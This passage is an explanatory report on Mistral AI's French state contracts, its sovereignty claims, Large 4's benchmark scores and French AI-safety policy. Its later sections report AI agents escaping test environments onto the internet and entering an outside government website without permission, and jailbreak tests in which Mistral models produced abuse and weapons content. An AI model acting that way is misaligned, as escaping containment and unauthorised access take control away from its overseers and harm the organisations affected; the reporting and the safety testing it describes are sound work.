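Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies worldwide provided 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French public bodies 10%. Even if the whole €1 billion came from software, French public orders would be worth only about €100 million a year. The French public customers include Dinum, the employment service France Travail and the Caisse des dépôts, a state-owned financial institution.

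Mensch would like the French state to use more of Mistral's products. He said that Luxembourg was deploying them across its central administration, but France was doing nothing on that scale. He wants European governments to concentrate their purchases on AI, where he thinks Europe is strong, instead of spreading subsidies among many digital services. Mistral would obviously benefit from this, but governments already buy a great deal of software. According to David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, 90% of the French state's spending on office software goes to suppliers from outside Europe, above all Microsoft.

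Defence is one of the areas where the French state uses Mistral heavily. The company works with the armed forces ministry and with France's allies, under export controls. Mensch gave no value for these contracts. He said Mistral advises the ministry on how reliable its tools are but claims no say over their final use, because a company lacks the democratic legitimacy to tell an army what it may do. This makes Mistral an easier supplier than an American company that restricts military uses. It also leaves any limits entirely to the government and parliament.

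The most visible civilian contract covers an AI assistant for public employees. The state began testing it in the ministries in autumn 2025, using the Mistral Medium model. In May 2026, Amiel told the inquiry that the assistant used Mistral's "best models", but did not name a version. The assistant runs on servers belonging to Outscale, a subsidiary of the French software company Dassault Systèmes. The servers have the SecNumCloud certificate, which the national cybersecurity agency gives to cloud services that meet strict security requirements and are protected from foreign law.

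Amiel said that 10,000 employees were testing the assistant and that the government planned to make it generally available during 2026. He presented the matter as urgent because employees were already secretly using free consumer tools at work, and he feared that the state would lose them before it had anything to offer. A month later, in June, Lecornu promised a million public employees a tool that appears to be an extension of the same project.

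### What counts as sovereign

Mistral calls its products sovereign, and they mostly meet its own definition, which is that customers should control their data, models, computing power and deployed systems. Open weights help with all four. A ministry that has downloaded a model can adapt it, run it on French servers and keep it even if Mistral changes its prices or disappears. This appeals to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral is courting them with Large 4, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

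The definition leaves out who owns the supplier and who makes the chips. French and German officials disagree about ownership. Chatelain said France considers both a company's nationality and the origin of its capital, while Germany would admit more suppliers from outside Europe. Le Hénanff has been working with Germany since November 2025 on criteria such as the location of a company's headquarters, data and staff. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, wants a stricter test. She told the deputies that a legal entity in Europe is not enough, and that foreigners must not control the company and its data must never come under American jurisdiction.

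Mistral probably passes her test. Mensch said in May that venture capital funds held less than 30% of the company, though that figure predates the September round, which brought in Samsung and BlackRock. Mensch turns down offers to buy Mistral and intends to list it on a stock exchange eventually. O pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg controls Facebook with a minority of its shares, so a founder can take foreign money without losing control. But Mensch acknowledged that part of the return on Mistral goes to the United States through American funds.

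Mistral clearly depends on foreign chips. It trained Large 4 on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia is one of its shareholders. Mensch asked whether Europe could compete in AI without depending on outside suppliers and answered "obviously no". He thinks of sovereignty as bargaining power, and argues that a country has it only if it produces and exports some digital services instead of importing them all.

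This is more realistic than full independence, but Mistral does not yet provide much bargaining power, because it depends on Nvidia chips that it could not easily replace, while American companies could easily do without its models. O named ASML's machines and 5G equipment as technologies that Europeans still control, but not AI models. "Sovereign" therefore describes the use of Mistral's models better than their production. If an American supplier cut France off, the ministries could keep using the models they had, but Mistral would struggle to train many new ones.

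### How good Mistral Large 4 is

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model is a mixture of experts with about one trillion parameters. For each token, it uses only 4 of its 128 specialised sub-networks, plus a shared one, so 49 billion parameters are active at a time. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that some reports give 52 billion because they include the layers that handle input and output.

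Mistral published the weights for Large 4 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October, after three more weeks of training, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. A compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, so a ministry or a medium-sized company could host it.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis provides the best independent scores. Its general index covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The last two rows below are for the published version of Large 4. Mistral reported those scores from Artificial Analysis's tests.

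| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Chinese open-weight models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, older version | 38 (preview) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39 | Claude Opus 5.5 58; GPT-6 Luna 38 |
| General index, version of 27 October | 25 (preview) | – | Claude Opus 5.5 58; Muse Spark Open 25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 41% | GLM-5.3 40%; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 31% | Muse Spark Open 6% |
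| Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57%; MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56% | – |

On the older index, the preview ranked 64th of 225 models. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it was the best model from outside the United States and China, but ranked behind open models from four Chinese companies.

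Mistral Large 4 scored 25 points on the new index, down from 38 on the old one. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an ActuIA article, explains that 60% of the index's tests are now private or have secret answers. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, stayed at 58. Large 4 therefore went from 20 points behind Opus 5.5 to 33. Developers may have trained the open models too closely on public tests, or the new tests may be harder for weaker models.

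The extra training has probably narrowed that gap only a little. It raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench from 28% to 41%, but Terminal-Bench is one of nine tests in the index. If the tests count about equally, the improvement adds one to two points to the index score.

Mistral's claim to have the best open model for coding was defensible at the end of October, though its lead over GLM-5.3 was one point. Its claim to lead in defensive cybersecurity is weaker, because its own chart shows two Chinese models scoring higher on the Cyber Index. Large 4 beats leading American models on one part of that index, which requires reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it, but those models score near zero because they refuse the task, so the result doesn't measure their skill.

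Mensch has called the American lead "not extremely large". At the hearing in May he said that all companies' models were getting steadily better at hacking at the same time, and that Mistral's could find every vulnerability credited to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That is possible, but a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that it exists. The general scores do not support him, and neither does Mistral's own published comparison. Graders who did not know which model had written each coding answer preferred Large 4 to each of three Chinese rivals, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) also judged that Large 4 could not rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and called its running cost its biggest flaw.

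Several French publications have concluded that Mistral now sells independence more than performance. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* describes the company as well behind in the race for the best model and looking for another market. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, on the site Developpez, says a shortage of computing power and funding turned Mistral from a rival of OpenAI into a supplier of European sovereignty. Mistral came close to agreeing when it announced the September round. It said the question of who can build the most powerful model belonged to the "first wave" of generative AI, and that customers now want control.

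This is a sensible business for a company with Mistral's resources, and many office tasks do not need the best model. But independence cannot make up for every difference in quality. Amiel told the inquiry that he feared offering public employees tools that nobody would use. If the assistant is noticeably worse than the ones on their own phones, many of them will keep using those instead.

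## What French ministers and Mistral say and do about AI safety

Since 2023, French ministers and Mistral have largely agreed that governments should regulate the uses of AI and put few duties on the companies that train the models. This position had become harder to defend by late 2026, because some of the most worrying failures were happening inside the laboratories, before any customer had used the models.

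### The AI Act dispute of 2023

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. A spam filter would face almost no obligations, while a program that ranks job applicants would face many. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because a single model can serve thousands of purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of what the law now calls general-purpose models. That autumn Spain, which chaired the talks between governments, proposed stricter duties for the most powerful models.

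France, Germany and Italy came out against this on 10 November 2023, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of the meeting. The three governments then proposed in a joint paper that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should deal with applications because the risk lay there. Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, also feared that heavy duties would leave Europe dependent on American models when it had barely begun to build its own. Macron repeated the point in December, when he warned against regulating things that Europe would "no longer produce or invent".

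In November 2023, when Mistral was seven months old, Mensch wrote that he supported the AI Act as a product-safety law but found "systemic risk" ill-defined. He compared models to programming languages, which nobody bans even though criminals can use them to write malware. Cédric O went further and said the rules could kill the company. Both men were then on the commission advising the government on AI. O later claimed that the provisions he objected to appeared only in September 2023. That is hard to reconcile with an open letter he helped organise in June 2023, in which European executives attacked the Parliament's rules for these models.

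The critics included members of the Parliament, many AI researchers and Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the law, who said Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest. Their main argument was that if a model will explain how to make a weapon, only its developer can correct faults like this. A bank that rents the model cannot inspect its training data or retrain it. A law aimed at users would also make thousands of companies test for the same problem with less information than the developer has. Mensch's comparison of models to programming languages does not answer this argument, because a programming language does not provide finished malware.

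Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and France dropped its remaining reservations in February 2024. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, though the documentation duties are lighter for open-weight models. Stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Its developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply the stricter rules to models below the threshold.

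France therefore failed to keep binding duties out of the law but got a narrow version of them. When negotiators agreed the threshold, probably only one or two American models exceeded it, and Mistral's were far below it. Mistral weakened the sovereignty argument on 26 February 2024 by announcing a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Several members of the Parliament felt they had made concessions to a European champion that was already negotiating with an American giant.

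### From a safety summit to an action summit

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where France and 27 other countries signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. South Korea hosted the second in May 2024, and Paris was to host the next. In its *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* (2024), the French Ministère de l'économie lent a part-time budget adviser to the secretariat of the "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle". The French word *sécurité* can mean both safety and security. The British government was already writing about an "AI Action Summit" in May, so the French administration was probably still using the old title.

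The renamed summit had a wider programme, with five themes: AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance. Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for Macron, had already taken this tone in her commission's March 2024 report, which advised the French to stop demonising AI but not to idealise it. Shortly before the summit, Macron said that it was dangerous for some countries to have no rules, but that Europe could also adopt too many. At the summit he promised simpler rules and promoted the private investment he had just announced.

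About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They agreed to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, study the effects on jobs and energy use, and cooperate on governance. In a short passage on safety, they praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary promises companies had made there. They made no new commitment on dangerous models and left out the earlier warning about catastrophic harm.

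The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The US government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

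Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought AI systems might amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and that governments were not treating this as urgent. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian researcher who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety presented in Paris, also said leaders had missed their chance to take the risks seriously. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, had urged governments not to sign the draft.

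The organisers replied that they had broadened the subject and kept safety within it. They could point to real work on cybersecurity. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, wrote a risk analysis with Inria, the data-protection authority and other public bodies and presented it on 7 February, according to an ANSSI press release. Nineteen countries co-signed it, and the agency also ran a crisis exercise for the summit, as ANSSI (2025) reported. But the analysis covered attacks on AI systems, while Amodei and Bengio were worried about what very capable systems might do themselves or help people to do. The organisers had much less work to point to on those risks.

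In Seoul, sixteen companies, including Mistral, had promised that by this summit they would publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. Several had done so when the summit opened, but Mistral had not. The hosts were well placed to press the company but chose to promote it instead.

### INESIA

Clara Chappaz, then minister delegate for AI, announced INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, on 31 January 2025. Its four members are ANSSI, Inria, PEReN (a state team that analyses digital platforms) and LNE, the national metrology laboratory (LNE, 2025). LNE has the longest record of evaluating AI systems, with more than 1,500 evaluations over fifteen years. Most of that experience is in language processing, image processing and robotics rather than frontier models.

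INESIA's task is to bring together existing bodies, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), and the government set it up without creating a new legal entity. It therefore cannot employ anyone or hold a budget itself, and the people who work on its projects remain employed by its members. The SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, leads it with the directorate-general for enterprise. Nicolas Roche heads the SGDSN.

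According to Indiplomacy, Chappaz said at INESIA's launch that the institute would help people understand AI models and so "use AI in confidence". She thus presented evaluation largely as a way to encourage adoption. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, also called INESIA "une première en Europe". That is wrong unless "Europe" means the European Union, because Britain had founded its own institute in November 2023.

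France joined Britain, Singapore, Japan and others in testing AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools). INESIA also held a science day on how AI affects the security of critical information systems (ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*). It did not publish its first work until 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents this as France's attempt to gain influence in AI security while far behind the United States and China in building models.

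More research money has started to come through Inria, one of the members, which launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). That is less than a third of the cost of Jean Zay's latest extension.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name three days after the Paris summit, began with £100 million and is a single organisation inside a ministry, with its own technical staff. Its legal powers are no greater than INESIA's, since neither can force a company to hand over a model. It tests models before release because the big American developers have agreed to let it. They have less reason to make such agreements with INESIA, a coordinating group of four French bodies that has only just begun to publish.

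The European Commission holds the legal power over general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and, since August 2026, fine its developer. If Mistral broke the rules on systemic risk, the Commission would pursue it, and INESIA could at most contribute expertise.

### Ministers in the 2026 debate

On 20 May 2026 the minister Anne Le Hénanff told the parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that she was delighted with the agreement to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and education. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, she said French and European companies had been waiting for the agreement, and she linked it to the need to simplify "le superflu" (the superfluous) in the rules. The delay doesn't affect the duties on general-purpose models. But her support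 for it weakens France's 2023 argument that Europe should regulate uses instead of models, because the delayed rules are the main ones on uses.

Le Hénanff gave her view of the wider danger on the radio on 15 June, just after the American government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. She said that AI was not the Wild West, because Europe had a framework to control it, and that the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependence, according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026). The framework was only partly in force, and her second point was about sovereignty rather than safety.

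The debate intensified in September, when leaders of American AI companies called for slower development. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several incidents in which AI systems left their closed test environments and went onto the internet, according to AFP (Noovo Info, *Ralentir le développement de l'IA*, 2026). In France, Marguerite Brac de La Perrière asked in an opinion piece whether the AI Act was adequate for the risks these leaders described (DSIH, *Le Règlement IA est-il à la hauteur des risques dénoncés*). The Act covers part of the problem, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them and report serious incidents even before any customer uses them. France tried to keep these binding duties out of the law in 2023, but rules on applications would not have covered a failure during a laboratory test.

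Macron invited European researchers, practitioners and industrialists to a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée on 9 November, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). This returned the subject to his agenda 21 months after his own summit, where he had made it a minor theme. A meeting requires little commitment, so staff and money for INESIA or French support for stricter European rules would be better evidence of a change in policy.

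### Mensch on risk, agents and rivals

On 29 September Mensch told CNBC that the safety debate in the United States had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He said that AI agents with many tools can do unexpected things, that companies needed systems to contain them, and that Mistral already gives its customers monitoring systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral had no plans to slow down. Mensch's remarks combine views on agents and extreme risk with an accusation about motives, and the evidence for them is uneven.

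Recent evidence supports what he says about agents. Earlier that month an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission. In July Anthropic had described three tests in which its Claude models reached the internet and got into the real systems of outside organisations. Joint tests in which France took part also support him. In results published by UK AISI, the safer of two models behaved acceptably in about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35%. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation. This comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and data.

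"Negligence" may be a fair word for some of these failures. "Cover" is harder to accept, because the public knows about the July cases from Anthropic's own account of them. The day before Mensch spoke, OpenAI had cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it failed the company's safety standards. Cancelling a release is expensive, so OpenAI probably did not do it just for appearances. Outsiders would need a comparable account of Mistral's tests and incidents to judge whether it is more careful.

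Mensch has long dismissed extreme risk. In 2024 he told the New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence was about "creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in it. In October 2026 he again played down apocalyptic risks on the radio station France Inter, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). His argument does not address the risk that people can lose control of a system that is far from godlike, if it is good at tasks such as hacking and can work for a long time without supervision. Mensch himself says that models are steadily improving at hacking, and on France Inter he praised Large 4 because it can run "for hours and hours". The incidents of 2026 are small examples of the behaviour that Bengio and others warn about, though they do not prove that a catastrophe is coming.

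Mensch also suspects his rivals' motives, as does David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. Sacks told technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic". A slowdown that bound everyone could preserve the leaders' advantage, so Mistral has reason to be wary. But Mistral would gain if only the leaders slowed down, because Mensch expects his next generation of models to close much of the gap. Both sides have money at stake, which is little evidence of whether the models are dangerous.

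### What Mistral has signed and published

| Date | Commitment | What Mistral promised |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Child-safety principles of the charity Thorn | Keep child abuse material out of training data and outputs |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Follow detailed rules on transparency, copyright and, for systemic-risk models, safety |

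Mistral was one of the first companies to announce that it would sign the EU code, which Meta refused to sign. A week earlier, Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had joined other European executives in asking the Commission to suspend the main duties of the AI Act for two years, including those on general-purpose models. The two positions are compatible, since a company can dislike a law and still want a clear way to comply with it. By signing, Mistral accepted that developers of the most powerful models must assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, the last of which Mensch does not take very seriously in public.

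Mistral's early products had few safeguards. When it released its first model in September 2023, it said the model had no moderation mechanisms. It added a separate moderation tool for customers in November 2024. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security products, tested two of Mistral's models that handle images and text. Given prompts designed to defeat safeguards, the models were 60 times as likely as leading American models to produce text sexually exploiting children, and 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These differences are too large to ignore, although Enkrypt had a commercial interest in alarming results and Mistral has since replaced those models.

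Mistral Large 4 may be the company's first real test under the systemic-risk rules. If its chips ran at 40% efficiency for the full two months, training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twice the threshold. Even at 20% efficiency, the model would have reached the threshold. An estimate based on training data is less clear. By the same rule of thumb as for BLOOM, Mistral would have needed about 34 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is a lot of text, though some developers have used more. The Commission also counts later training and the computing used to generate artificial training data, so Large 4 is probably above the threshold.

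If it is, Mistral must notify the Commission and give it a full risk assessment, and the lighter rules for open-weight models do not apply. The scores Mistral reported for the published version do not show how often the model helps with dangerous requests. The model will reproduce real vulnerabilities, which American models refuse to do, and this helps both defenders and attackers.

Open weights make all of this more important. Mistral can monitor the agents it runs for customers and fix faults in its own service, but it cannot monitor a copy of Large 4 on someone else's servers. Anyone with enough skill and a few powerful chips can also train the safeguards out of the model.
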